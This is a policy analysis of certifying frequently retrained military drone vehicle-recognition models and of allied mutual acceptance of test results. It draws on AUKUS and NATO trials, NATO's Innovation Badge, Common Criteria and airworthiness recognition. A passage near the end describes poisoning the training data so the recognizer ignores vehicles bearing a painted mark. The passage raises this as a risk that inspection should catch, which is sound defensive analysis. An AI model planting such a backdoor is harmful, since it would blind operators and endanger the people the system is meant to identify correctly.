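Air Sight's low scores are in the areas that matter most once a model starts to change, with 55 for monitoring after certification and 58 for change management. The researchers acknowledge that they had no structured way to handle later updates. Because the total is an average, a zero for change management would have lowered it only to 72.5, and Air Sight would still have had moderate assurance. An authority would do better to set a minimum score for each area.

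Sridhar and colleagues would recertify a system if its accuracy fell below a threshold, its data or architecture changed by more than 30%, its conditions of use changed, or engineers changed how it handles uncertain cases. Retraining on nearly the same pictures might meet none of these conditions, even though it can cause many negative flips. When Sridhar and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the detector still found 75% of the objects. They considered the loss of performance minimal and the system suitable for level D. That may be reasonable for flight safety, but missing one object in four would probably be a problem for a unit that relies on the pictures.

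### Does a good process produce a good model?

Change plans and aviation standards both rely partly on sound procedures to produce sound models. But the experiments with different random seeds showed that the same procedure can produce a range of models, and B can't tell from an approval of the procedure where in that range the latest model falls.

Measuring the range would take an authority too long. If A made 26 good updates in a row, the authority could use the formula for trials without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 11% of A's updates are bad. To conclude that fewer than 1% are bad, it would need to see 299 good updates in a row. At one update a fortnight, that would take eleven and a half years, and A would surely have changed its process by then.

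Testing each version before release is much more effective. If one update in ten were bad and A released everything, the chance of at least one bad release in a year would be 94%. A test that catches nine out of ten bad updates would reduce that to 23%. A would still need to watch the model in service and be able to return to an earlier version.

The process still matters because the test results would mean little without it. If developers record where every picture came from, testers can check that no test image has leaked into the training data. Goodman and colleagues combined process and test in their prototype, which keeps a reserve set of weights and replaces it with newly trained weights only if they meet the performance and safety standards. The old weights must also fail those standards or, if the operators have chosen to maximize performance, be worse than the new ones. Operators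 can also require a person to approve the swap.

### A change plan for the recognizer

The plan below is an illustration, not any country's rule. It covers A's routine updates, about eighteen a year, which need only replays of recorded flights. It assumes that people check the recognizer's reports.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New pictures of approved vehicle classes, from approved cameras and regions, with the same network and training settings |
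| Excluded changes | A new class, camera, region or base model; fine-tuning by B or C; a connection to a weapon |
| Impact assessment | Expected gain; vehicles and conditions that could suffer; combined effect of all updates since certification |
| Accuracy test | Replays must rule out a loss of more than half a percentage point against both the previous version and the certified one |
| Protected vehicles | If the model calls more recorded ambulances military than the certified version did, A holds the release until testers and lawyers have looked at the cases |
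| Who tests | A team outside the developers, with hidden images, some of them from B and C |
| Release | Two drones per fleet first; the certified version stays available on every drone |
| Notice | B and C get the file's fingerprint, the test results and a list of changes before release |
| Expiry | After six months without a full test, or after two failed updates in a row |

Some harmless updates will trigger the ambulance rule by chance, because retraining changes which mistakes a model makes even when it doesn't make more of them. Someone then has to check the pictures involved, but there may be only a few, and checking them is a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a version that has got worse at recognizing ambulances.

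If B and C approve the plan once, they can check each new version much faster than they could run a full test campaign, mostly by reading results and testing it on their own hidden images. They would first have to test the recognizer with their own cameras, and if B fine-tunes its copy, B will need its own plan. The monitors that keep the drones within their altitude and separation limits would have a separate certificate, which none of these updates would affect.

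The plan works less well when the opponent adapts. Suppose the opponent starts covering its tanks with a new kind of netting, and A retrains the model on the first pictures of them. Tanks are an approved class, so A could release the update under the plan, even though the replays would not test it on the netting. Testing that requires pictures of netted tanks that the developers haven't used, and in the first weeks there may be only a handful for the developers and testers to share.

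## What joint allied trials have tested

A's allies may have photographed the same netted tanks from other angles, so A could ease the shortage by pooling pictures with them and testing the update together. Allied forces already train together often, but a joint test requires more than a joint exercise. The partners first agree on the question they want to answer, then run the same scenarios, record data in a form that all of them can analyse, apply the same measures and report the results together, including failures. An exercise might be considered a success if B's headquarters received pictures from A's drones throughout a mock battle. In a joint test, the partners would also count the vehicles that the recognizer missed when running on each country's aircraft, and compare the count with a limit they had set beforehand.

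The trials closest to A's problem come from AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its second pillar covers advanced technologies, including AI.

### Retraining and swapping models

On April 28, 2023, officials from the three countries watched a trial at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Drones flew a surveillance mission using AI that the partners had developed jointly. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) claimed several world firsts, including retraining models during flight and exchanging models between the three countries' drones.

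The exchange was an achievement, because a model won't run on another country's drone unless it is compatible with the drone's computer, software and image format. But a British model on an American drone gets its images from a different camera. To find out whether it performs as well there, the three partners would have to test each model on each aircraft. With one model and one type of aircraft per country, that makes nine combinations, or eighteen if they test each model before and after retraining.

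"Retraining in flight" may have meant online learning on board the drones, or engineers may have trained a new version on a computer near the airfield and sent it up by radio. A certifying authority would much prefer the second method, because somebody could record the new weights and run a quick test before the drone used them. Online learning doesn't include that pause unless engineers build one in.

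In early 2024 the partners tested a longer chain of steps at Project Convergence, a multinational experiment that the US Army hosts. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes how a British RedKite drone looked for opposing forces, using software that adjusted to the data it collected, and a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm the findings. The reports went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" oversaw them before an Australian XT-8 drone performed a simulated strike. A joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the drones, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.

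A chain like this makes false alarms easy to count, since the second drone's pictures show whether the first had found a vehicle. It is less useful for counting misses, because nobody sends a second drone to look at a truck that the first one overlooked. On a test range, though, the organizers know where every vehicle is and can work out the misses afterwards. They would also have to log the model's answers before the AI officer sees them, so that they measure the model separately from the officer.

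### Ten hours

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, said that being able to collect data, train the systems, test them and adapt to unanticipated threats "in less than 10-hours at the edge" was a "huge milestone". "The edge" means computers close to the fighting rather than in a distant data centre. At that speed, A could adapt to a new kind of netting on the day its drones first photographed it.

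Ten hours, however, leaves little time for testing. If three of those hours went to test flights and the drones met one vehicle a minute, there would be 180 encounters. Even if the new version got every one right, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.7%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 in the same time, the drones would have to meet nearly 17 vehicles a minute. Replaying recorded flights is much faster, but recordings made before the threat appeared don't include it. Sablon did not say how the partners divided the ten hours or what counted as a pass.

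She also said that the partners' system "allows for any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms" across the three countries. If each country contributes one of each, there are 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), not counting those that merge two countries' data. Testing all 81 from scratch to the 1-in-1,000 standard would take 242,595 encounters without a failure. Allies have the same problem with combinations of guns and shells.

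Sablon saw shared data as a main benefit of the partnership. She told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI only on American operational data. More varied data probably makes a recognizer less likely to fail in an unfamiliar region. But each country should hold back some of its pictures so that the partners can test the recognizer on pictures it wasn't trained on.

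According to the British account, the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", which means the trial did not count as a qualification.

### New versions of a submarine finder

The partners have also developed models that classify undersea data and help crews locate submarines. They tried out the models in March 2025 at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. "We tested new iterations of these algorithms against each other," Michael Moore, the Australian project lead, says in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Later that year the AI flew on an Australian P-8A Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft during the Talisman Sabre exercise. It analysed data in real time, and the crew made the decisions.

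After an update, an authority needs a direct comparison of versions, and Black Widow comes closer to providing one than the drone trials do. The strength of the evidence it could provide depends on whether the versions processed the same recordings and how often their results differed. If two versions are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the correct one in a case that only one gets right. By luck alone, the new version would be right in all four of four such cases about 6% of the time, and in all five of five about 3% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, a claim that the update is better therefore needs at least five such cases, even if the new version is right in all of them.

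An exercise may not provide five informative cases. If the aircraft met 20 submarines and exactly one version was right about one in ten of them, there would be only two, too few to tell the versions apart whatever the outcome. The partners could get more by replaying sonar recordings from earlier exercises, as long as nobody had trained a model on them. The Australian department says the tests increased the P-8A's advantage over opponents, but it publishes no measurements to support this.

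None of the four official accounts of these trials gives a rate of missed targets or false alarms, the number of encounters, a pass mark, or scores from before and after retraining. None mentions repeat tests on targets that the old model already recognized, so a reader can't tell whether retraining caused any negative flips.

The governments may have measured all this. They have good reason to keep some of it secret, since a table of misses would show an opponent which vehicles to hide among. But they could say how many encounters there were, and whether they set a pass mark beforehand, without helping anyone evade the drones.

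On the public evidence, the three countries can move models between their aircraft and update them together, perhaps within hours. Joint certification would require this ability, which nobody could have taken for granted in 2022. But the evidence doesn't show that an updated model is fit for use, because a model that loads correctly on all three countries' drones could still mistake ambulances for tanks.

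### Testing between exercises

The AUKUS trials were months apart, while A issues an update every two weeks. To keep up, A, B and C would need a permanent way to test together, and allies built something like it for the war in Afghanistan. From 2010 the Afghan Mission Network linked the national networks of countries in the NATO-led force, so that one country's software could, for example, send a medical evacuation request to another's. A coalition working group tested such exchanges from end to end in linked laboratories with copies of the national systems. There, a country could check whether its new software garbled an ally's messages before connecting it to the live network.

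This kind of testing suits software that passes messages. A request for a helicopter either arrives with the right coordinates or doesn't, so a single failure reveals a fault. But image-recognition software always gets some images wrong, so the partners would have to agree on a tolerable error rate and run thousands of cases to measure it.

Even so, A, B and C could copy the linked laboratories. B and C would each keep a computer like the ones on their drones, along with images that A never sees. When A finished a new version, the laboratories would run it overnight and report each country's scores separately. Suppose an update raised accuracy from 94% to 96% on A's images and from 93% to 94.5% on B's, but cut it from 92% to 90% on C's. The average would rise by half a point, and C would have no reason to keep the old version unless it saw its own result. Testing this way would catch many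 negative flips.

NATO's larger trials in 2026 mostly tested whether products work together. From May 11 to 22, companies brought more than 60 counter-drone systems and 40 command-and-control applications to the Netherlands. NCIA, the alliance's communications agency, says in *Allies and industry test the latest counterdrone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) that the aim was to find out which could fit into NATO's defences.

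In October, NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops new capabilities, combined trials of networks, targeting and counter-drone systems in a two-week series in Latvia. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command, said he wanted companies and NATO to find out early what problems they had to solve (Cazalet, 2026, *Destroying 9 million drones a year*). Manufacturers also used the time on the range to improve their products.

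Changing software during a trial is a sensible use of an experiment, but it makes the results hard to use for certification. If a company misses a target on Monday, changes its software overnight and hits the target on Tuesday, the two results belong to different versions. It would be misleading to combine them into a 50% success rate, or to drop Monday's miss and report 100% from a single shot.

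### NATO's innovation ranges

The allies' leaders set up a more regular programme in June 2025 by endorsing NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025). It aims to bring new products into service, generally within 24 months of identifying a need. Within that period, countries should generally finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible product. This is fast for military procurement, but A would issue 26 versions of its recognizer in those 12 months.

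The plan does call for continuous, step-by-step testing, and it created the Innovation Ranges, standing sites where companies can try their products in realistic conditions. ASDNews (2026) lists five pilot ranges:

- uncrewed systems in Latvia
- cyber and information technology in Estonia
- communications in Finland and Sweden, which lead one range together
- underwater systems in Italy
- autonomous systems for shallow waters in the Netherlands

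In July 2026 NATO still described the ranges as a pilot. The work at a Finnish event in December 2025 included AI that helps commanders make decisions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* (2026).

Latvia's range, in the Sēlija training area, held its first campaign from March 9 to 13, 2026. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, tested drones and counter-drone systems. The site has room to fly fast interceptors at high altitude and to operate electronic warfare equipment in the open.

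Some of the interceptors rely on trained models, much like A's recognizer. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone journey*, describes Blaze, a four-rotor interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics. A radar detects the target, Blaze uses computer vision to follow it and close in, and an operator decides whether to set off the warhead. Retraining the vision software could cause negative flips there too. For example, Blaze might get better at following large attack drones but start losing small ones.

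Blaze brought down its target in front of visiting officials at Sēlija in May. Another company's interceptor, the Kreuger 100, hit on its first and third attempts and missed on its second. These were demonstrations, not scored tests, and a few shots are weak evidence about the effect of an update. Two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, so a retrained interceptor could be far worse than its predecessor and still do as well in a demonstration.

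### The Innovation Badge

The action plan also announced NATO Innovation Badges, which are meant to let allies find products that have already been tested. According to the UK Defence Journal, a senior NATO official told a briefing in Riga in May 2026 that each badge would give a product a score from one to ten for each of several scenarios, such as defending a single site, a border or a convoy. A buyer could then see if a system that does well at an airbase does badly on the road. Observers from other ranges would attend the tests to keep the method consistent. Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia were helping NATO adapt a European civilian standard for the purpose, according to another UK Defence Journal article.

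Under the badge scheme, testers only report how well a product did, and each country decides for itself whether a score of six is good enough. "It's not a certification," the official said. Allies will find the scheme easier to agree on because none of them has to accept another's pass mark, but a country whose regulations require a certificate will still have to produce one.

A single-digit score is also a coarse measure. If an eight meant eight interceptions in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between 44% and 97%, and an updated version that scored seven might well be better than the old one. The score would be more useful to buyers if NATO also printed the number of attempts and the types of drone that got through.

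Changes to a system are a problem for the badge too, because it applies to the configuration that was tested. Like a certificate, it needs a configuration baseline. The official said that a system might keep its badge after minor updates. According to one of the two articles, significant changes require a retest, while according to the other they reduce the badge's validity, which could mean that it survives in a weakened form. When the official spoke, the member countries were still negotiating what counts as a minor update and how often companies must return for testing. No expiry date had been announced.

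Retrained models could fall on either side of that undecided line, because an interceptor's maker could call retraining a minor update in good faith. The best way to decide would be a quick comparison of the old and new versions, as with legal reviews.

Even with a good rule, the ranges would have too few places. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, wanted companies to be able to retest for a new badge whenever they changed their systems, according to Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter drone vendor pool for nations* (2026). He hoped for a campaign about every six weeks, but Latvia planned five for 2026, two months apart. If 16 products changed every fortnight and each version needed a retest, the ranges would have to run 416 retests a year. Five campaigns with 17 companies each provide only 85 places. Most updates would therefore have to count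 as minor, or most badges would apply to versions no longer in use. A system that earns a badge in September may be meaningfully different by December, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter drone problem*.

NATO expected to award the first pilot badges after the September 2026 campaign, but it is unclear whether it has awarded any. On November 5, it launched the counter-drone marketplace that the badges were supposed to serve (NATO, 2026). The allies had promised in July that the marketplace's products would be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible", as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *NATO to create C-UAS marketplace as allies announce USD 40 billion investment*.

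The marketplace began with 16 products from five companies. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, lists the four scenarios that they cover.

| Scenario | What the system has to protect |
|---|---|
| Point | A small installation or a command post |
| Area | A site up to 3 km across, such as an airbase |
| Border | A 20 km stretch |
| Convoy | Up to 300 m of vehicles moving at up to 50 km/h |

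These sizes are useful to testers because they define the approved use more precisely than a phrase like "border protection" would. But they leave out the weather, the number of attackers and the kind of drone, any of which could affect a trained model's performance more than the length of the convoy.

Allied countries and Ukraine had already deployed the chosen products, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026), which doesn't mention badges. NATO also set aside €3.1 million for countries and its own commands to test the products further. Service in Ukraine is in some ways better evidence than a score from a test range, because the opponent is trying to get through. But that evidence applies only to the version Ukrainian crews used and the drones Russia was flying at the time.

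The marketplace's framework contracts run for 18 months. Palestini estimated that drone tactics changed every two to three weeks on average in 2023–2025. At that rate, they would change 26 to 39 times during a contract. NATO plans regular competitions to bring in newer products, but these won't show whether a recent update made a listed product worse. A country that wants to buy a product should ask the company which version was used in Ukraine, and have its own testers try the current version before relying on that record.

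## When one country can accept another's test results

A country can use some of an ally's test results and repeat the other tests itself. Mutual acceptance means that countries use each other's test results or certificates instead of repeating the work. Allies have long done this with guns, aircraft and computer products, under agreements that differ mainly in how much each country has to take on trust.

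### From a method to a certificate

Suppose A has tested version 13 of its recognizer on 2,995 encounters with vehicles and reports no failures. That is just enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. B could accept any of five things from A, each of which requires more trust than the one before it.

| What B accepts | What B still does itself | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|
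| Test method | Runs all the trials | That the method measures something useful |
| Raw data | Counts the failures and calculates the failure rate | That A recorded every trial completely and honestly |
| Test report | Decides whether the result meets the requirement | A's counting and its definition of a failure |
| Judgment of compliance | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A's reading of the requirement |
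| Certificate | Puts the system into service | A's view of acceptable risk, and its readiness to withdraw approval |

Whether B gets A's raw data or only its report can decide whether B accepts the system. Suppose that in three encounters the recognizer called an ambulance an "unknown vehicle", and A didn't count these as failures because nobody would have attacked. B thinks they should count. With the raw data, B would find three failures in 2,995 encounters, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.6 in 1,000, and version 13 would miss the requirement. If B had only A's report, it would see no failures and pass version 13.

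Raw data therefore requires less trust than any other result A could send. It also reveals the most about A's cameras, missions and blind spots, so A will be least willing to share it.

### Common test procedures

The United States, Britain, France and Germany wrote the International Test Operations Procedures together. Each procedure gives step-by-step instructions for one kind of test on military equipment, including the conditions, the instruments and the measurements to record. If French testers follow a procedure, German testers know how the French got their figures and can use them without repeating the test. Each country keeps its own requirements, so Germany can still reach a different conclusion from the same figures.

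Even an agreement this modest would help with AI, because two countries can correctly report very different failure rates for the same model. Suppose a recognizer gets 5% of single pictures wrong. A drone that photographs each vehicle five times and uses the majority result would misidentify only about 1.2 vehicles in 1,000, if the errors were independent. One country could then report a failure rate of 5% and another 0.12%. A common procedure would specify what counts as a trial, what counts as a failure, and who labels the pictures.

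The United States also has agreements under which allies test together or use each other's ranges. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, counted 12 such agreements with single countries in fiscal year 2023 and two with groups of countries. One group includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The other, which DOT&E says was formed in January 2021, includes France, Germany, Italy and Britain. According to DOT&E, projects under these agreements let partners share test data and costs, and standardize how they test and analyse results.

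*Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) recommends using these agreements for AI. Countries can pay for each use of an ally's range, which is quicker to arrange than a jointly owned test centre. B could rent a snowy range from C for a week. Stanley-Lockman adds that a system that performs predictably in an unfamiliar place gives allies better grounds for confidence than more tests at home would.

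But these agreements work project by project. DOT&E had 33 project arrangements in effect in fiscal year 2024, 16 of them new or amended that year. A separate arrangement for every fortnightly update would mean 26 a year for A's recognizer alone, so a single arrangement would have to cover the whole series of updates.

A country that uses an ally's range or buys its equipment also doesn't have to accept the ally's test results. For example, the Pentagon tests allied products itself under its Foreign Comparative Testing programme. Stanley-Lockman counts 280 projects in the programme that led to purchases over 40 years.

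### Inspectors who work for an ally

Suppose B buys its drones from a factory in A. Sending inspectors abroad for each delivery would be expensive, so STANAG 4107 lets B ask A's government inspectors to check the factory's work on B's behalf. NATO published the current edition in June 2025. Ukraine, which isn't a NATO member, adopted the text as a military standard that October (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *NATO Mutual Government Quality Assurance (GQA) Process*, 2025).

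B first lists what might go wrong with the contract and why. For a recognizer, B might write that test images could leak into the training data because developers and testers share a file server. B ranks these risks by multiplying a score for likelihood by a score for impact, then sends A a formal request. A can accept all of the request, part of it or none.

If A accepts, its inspectors plan and carry out checks based on those risks, then report back. They must send a closure report even if B doesn't ask for one. If they find a serious deficiency that prevents them from continuing, they must tell B immediately. The two countries reassess the risks throughout, so one request could probably cover a year of updates.

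These inspectors could be very useful to B, because they work on the supplier's premises and might see training data that A won't send abroad. But they check only whether the supplier meets the contract's quality requirements, so they have no reason to look for leaked images unless the contract mentions them. An inspector whose experience is in checking welds may also not know how to trace an image through a training set, although the standard expects inspectors to know the supplier's techniques.

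Under NATO's standard, inspectors also don't decide whether to accept the product or certify it as airworthy or seaworthy. B would be accepting A's inspection work but would still have to make those decisions about the drone itself. The United States ratified even this limited agreement with reservations, according to the US procurement rule *246.406 Foreign governments*.

### Recognizing another country's aviation authority

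The 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognize each other's civil airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. It excludes military aircraft, so air forces have had to arrange recognition among themselves.

European defence ministries can accept one another's airworthiness findings through the European Defence Agency, which publishes common airworthiness requirements and a recognition procedure. One military authority answers a standard questionnaire about its legal powers, staff, independence and oversight of industry. A second authority studies the answers, visits if it wants to, and states which of the first authority's activities it recognizes and under what conditions. The second authority can then use the first's findings for its own certificate without repeating all the work, but it remains responsible for the aircraft it flies.

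Under the procedure, a country first establishes that the other's authority is competent, and only then considers its results. This suits systems that are updated often, because B could assess A's authority once and rely on it many times. But an authority's competence in metal fatigue doesn't show that it can test image models, and few authorities have a record of doing so yet. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, found that military aviation lagged behind civil aviation in adapting its rules to AI, and proposed a STANAG on the subject.

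Airworthiness also covers only flight safety, so B could accept A's airworthiness certificate in full and still know almost nothing about how the recognizer handles ambulances.

### Common Criteria certificates

Computer security is a closer precedent because its products change often. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. The developer states what the product is meant to protect and against which threats. An independent laboratory checks those claims, and a national authority issues a certificate that other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept.

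The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Many of them accept certificates without issuing any. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cyber security agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. Britain still recognizes other members' certificates.

Members now automatically accept a narrower range of each other's certificates than they once did. Evaluations have seven levels, each more thorough than the one below. Members used to accept certificates up to level 4, according to the certification consultancy Corsec in *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. The arrangement that replaced the old one on September 8, 2014 covers certificates only up to level 2, plus those that follow a collaborative protection profile, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the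 context of the CCRA* by the German cybersecurity agency BSI. A collaborative protection profile is a common set of requirements for one type of product.

The narrowing makes sense because deeper evaluations depend more on the laboratory's judgment, which gives other countries more reason to wonder whether their own laboratories would have agreed. A shared profile leaves less to judgment, so allies who want to accept each other's AI certificates would do better to begin with a profile for vehicle recognizers than with a general certificate for military AI. The profile would list the vehicle types, the conditions and the mistakes that count.

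A member of the arrangement may also decline to recognize a certificate for a product it intends to use to protect classified information. A similar exception for AI could cover most of what the allies want to share.

### When a certified product changes

The Common Criteria Development Board's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets rules for changes to certified products. The developer tests the new version, works out which parts of the old evidence the change affects, and sends its analysis to the authority that issued the certificate. The authority decides whether the change is minor or major.

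If the change is minor, the authority lists the new version, with its own identifier, under the existing certificate and publishes a short report on what changed. A laboratory usually doesn't test the product again, though it may have to check changes in how the developer works. If the change is major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product and reuses whatever earlier results still apply. The authority then issues a new certificate, and later changes are measured against that version. Authorities normally add versions with minor changes for up to two years after certification.

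The rules also require re-evaluation when a set of minor changes has a major combined effect. Japan's certification body goes further in IPA's *Enhancing information security* and tells developers to assess both the total change from the originally certified product and the change from the previous version. The change plan for A's recognizer already requires both comparisons.

CCDB offers no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones. It distinguishes the extent of a change from its effect on the evidence. Rewriting the source code of a product certified at the lowest level can still be a minor change, because that evaluation did not rely on the code.

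Retraining usually has the opposite effect. The evidence for a recognizer consists mostly of test results, and after retraining those results are from the old weights. By CCDB's logic, every retraining is therefore a major change until a test shows otherwise. This applies even if version 14 has the same network, intended use and written claims as version 13, which A could cite to argue that little has changed.

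Re-evaluating the system 26 times a year would be impractical. But if the authority called every update minor, the original certificate would cover another 52 versions after two years of maintenance, and no independent laboratory would have tested any of them. A reasonable compromise is to call an update minor only if it passes the tests in a pre-approved change plan and people outside the development team run those tests.

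B would be flying someone else's model near a battlefield, so it would also want to see more than Common Criteria members do. Under Common Criteria, only the developer and the authority see the developer's full analysis, and the published report can omit proprietary details. CCDB assumes that authorities trust the developer enough and that there is some way to keep their decisions consistent, which are large assumptions for B to make.

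A separate procedure covers products that haven't changed while attackers have improved. It is the nearest equivalent to what the allies need when an opponent adopts new netting. The certificate holder can request a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory tests the product against current attacks. If the product does worse than before, the holder can keep the certificate valid by publishing the report, with the lower level of resistance on record. Otherwise, the authority archives the certificate.

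This arrangement is weak because the holder decides whether to ask for a new test, and a company that expects a bad result has little reason to. B and C would themselves need the right to demand a new test of A's recognizer.

Common Criteria certificates also expire. Since June 2019, they have moved to an archive five years after issue unless the holder has extended them, and A would issue 130 versions of its recognizer in that time.

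### What EU law requires

EU members accept each other's approvals for many civil goods, but the EU treaty lets them depart from the ordinary rules for arms to protect their essential security interests. Recent laws have tried to reduce the obstacles this creates. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2643 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which set up a defence industry programme, has an article headed "Facilitation of the cross-certification process", though facilitating the process is weaker than requiring one country to accept another's certificate. According to the Council of the EU's text, the regulation also orders a working group to identify legal, regulatory and administrative obstacles.

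A further package followed in October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) describes laws that simplify defence procurement and speed up permits. EPRS's *Omnibus V* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also lists easier investment and faster construction of defence infrastructure as aims. Neither summary mentions mutual recognition of defence certificates.

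The EU's cybersecurity law for digital products wouldn't fill the gap, because it excludes products developed or modified exclusively for defence, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. So even if A and B were both EU members, they should plan to make their own agreement.

### Whether B can rely on A's tests

Repeating A's tests would waste time and money if five conditions hold: B runs the version that A tested, uses it in comparable conditions, has reason to think A's method is adequate, can inspect the evidence, and will hear promptly about changes. But suppose B will fly version 13 partly over mountains, while A tested it only over farmland and refuses to release its training data.

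B can check that it has the same version as A by comparing the fingerprints of their files. If B had to convert the file for its own computer, the fingerprints will differ, but B can run a few thousand reference pictures through its copy and compare the answers with A's. This premise can therefore hold for a frozen model, but it would fail if the drones kept learning while in use. Stanley-Lockman warns that existing certifications won't necessarily account for behavior that a system learns later.

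The conditions are not comparable, at least not all of them. If 60% of the vehicles B encounters are on farmland like A's and 40% are in the mountains, then

B's failure rate = 0.6 × farmland rate + 0.4 × mountain rate

If B accepts A's results, it can skip the farmland trials but must still run all the mountain trials. A's tests put the farmland failure rate below 0.1%. If B runs 299 mountain encounters without a failure, it can put the mountain rate below 1% and its overall rate below 0.46%. (The farmland and mountain bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so B can be at least 90% confident in the overall bound.) To show in this way that its overall rate is below 0.1%, B would need 2,995 mountain encounters without a failure, as many as in A's entire test.

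CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes what a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts could agree on. They recommend testing a system in conditions as close as possible to those expected in use, and looking for new hazards before using it in a new operational context. By that standard, B's mountain flights need their own tests even if A's farmland tests were perfect.

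A good report would show B most of what it needs to know about A's method, such as how many flights the encounters came from and what counted as a failure. But B can't see the training data, so it can't check whether test pictures had leaked into it or whether it included any pictures of mountains. A's refusal therefore weakens the premises about use and method as well as the one about evidence.

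The missing data needn't rule out acceptance, because B can measure how well the model recognizes vehicles without knowing how A trained it. But tests are unlikely to reveal a flaw that appears only in special circumstances. For example, somebody could have planted training pictures that teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a particular painted mark. Tests that don't include the mark wouldn't reveal this flaw. If B could inspect the training data, it would have a chance of finding the planted pictures, though it might still miss them.

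The last premise depends on A keeping B informed. A has to announce version 14 before B installs it and report any faults it later finds in version 13, which B may still be flying. If A discovers that version 13 mistakes a common type of ambulance for an army truck, a notice sent with the next release could arrive nearly two weeks late. NATO's explosives agreement already requires authorities to pass on changes. The allies could extend that duty to failures and set a deadline in hours.

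On these facts, B could reasonably use A's farmland results, preferably as raw data. B shouldn't accept A's certificate, because the certificate approves the recognizer for conditions different from B's.

### Secrecy and commercial limits

A has good reasons not to share its training data. The pictures show where its drones have flown and how much detail their cameras capture. Some may have come from another ally, which would have to agree before A passed them on. If a company trained the model, it may also own the training data, just as manufacturers often own the data on their ammunition.

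Senior officials have complained about the rules on sharing. Most recently, Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reported in late November that Admiral Pierre Vandier blamed outdated security policies for limiting how allies share classified information, and so for holding back NATO's use of AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look dysfunctional, so the remarks shouldn't count as evidence until a transcript or independent report confirms them, and none has surfaced so far.

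*Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) is better evidence of a related problem. A NATO official said in May that the 32 allies were sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. If even data bought from companies needs these, A's secret drone pictures are unlikely to be easier to share. An exception that took a month to arrange would come too late, because the AI system would have moved on by two versions.

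### Partial remedies

The allies can reduce how much they need to trust each other without opening all their files. The easiest step is for A's authority to sign each version's fingerprint with a secret key. B can then use the matching public key to confirm that the authority approved this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the model works, and it covers only the files that went into the fingerprint, so the allies should include the settings and the software that prepares the images.

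B can also add mountain pictures to its secret test set, run every new version on them at home and send A only the scores. If C wants to test the recognizer before A is willing to hand over the weights, A could lend C a sealed computer that accepts pictures and returns the recognizer's answers.

A may suspect that B changed the test after seeing the results. To rule this out, B can send A a fingerprint of the pictures and labels before the test. In a dispute, a referee whom both countries trust could check that the files match the fingerprint. But the fingerprint doesn't prove that B labeled the pictures correctly. If B reports 12 failures in 600 encounters and A blames five of them on bad labels, the failure rate is 2% by B's count and about 1.2% by A's, and somebody has to look at the pictures to find out which is right.

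Secret sets also tend to be small. With 600 encounters, even a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. The set can't reveal failures caused by a kind of netting or a planted mark that doesn't appear in it.

When A can't release pictures, it can share a detailed test report. The report should give the version's fingerprint, the number of flights and encounters, the definition of a failure, any trials A threw out, and the errors for each vehicle type and terrain. B could then see, for example, that A made no mountain flights. The CNAS experts also want governments to share lessons about testing and to publish parts of their procedures. But B can't verify A's counts from the report alone, and A may have to remove the most useful rows because they reveal its weak points.

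B could check A's counting by sending an officer to watch its tests, as NATO plans to do with observers from other ranges for its Innovation Badge. The officer could confirm that A tested the signed version and didn't discard bad runs, without taking any test pictures home. Attending all 26 tests a year would be tedious, so B might choose five at random, without warning A. If A had manipulated three of the 26, the officer would have about a 49% chance of seeing at least one of them. The officer would still learn little about what happened before the test, including whether A's developers had already trained the system on the test pictures.

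An automatic expiry date protects B if the other arrangements fail. B's acceptance of version 13 might lapse after six weeks unless A sends a new report or B repeats its own tests. If A forgets to announce a fault or chooses not to, B still stops relying on the old results when the acceptance lapses, without having to accuse A of hiding something. Five years, as in the Common Criteria, would be far too long for this purpose.

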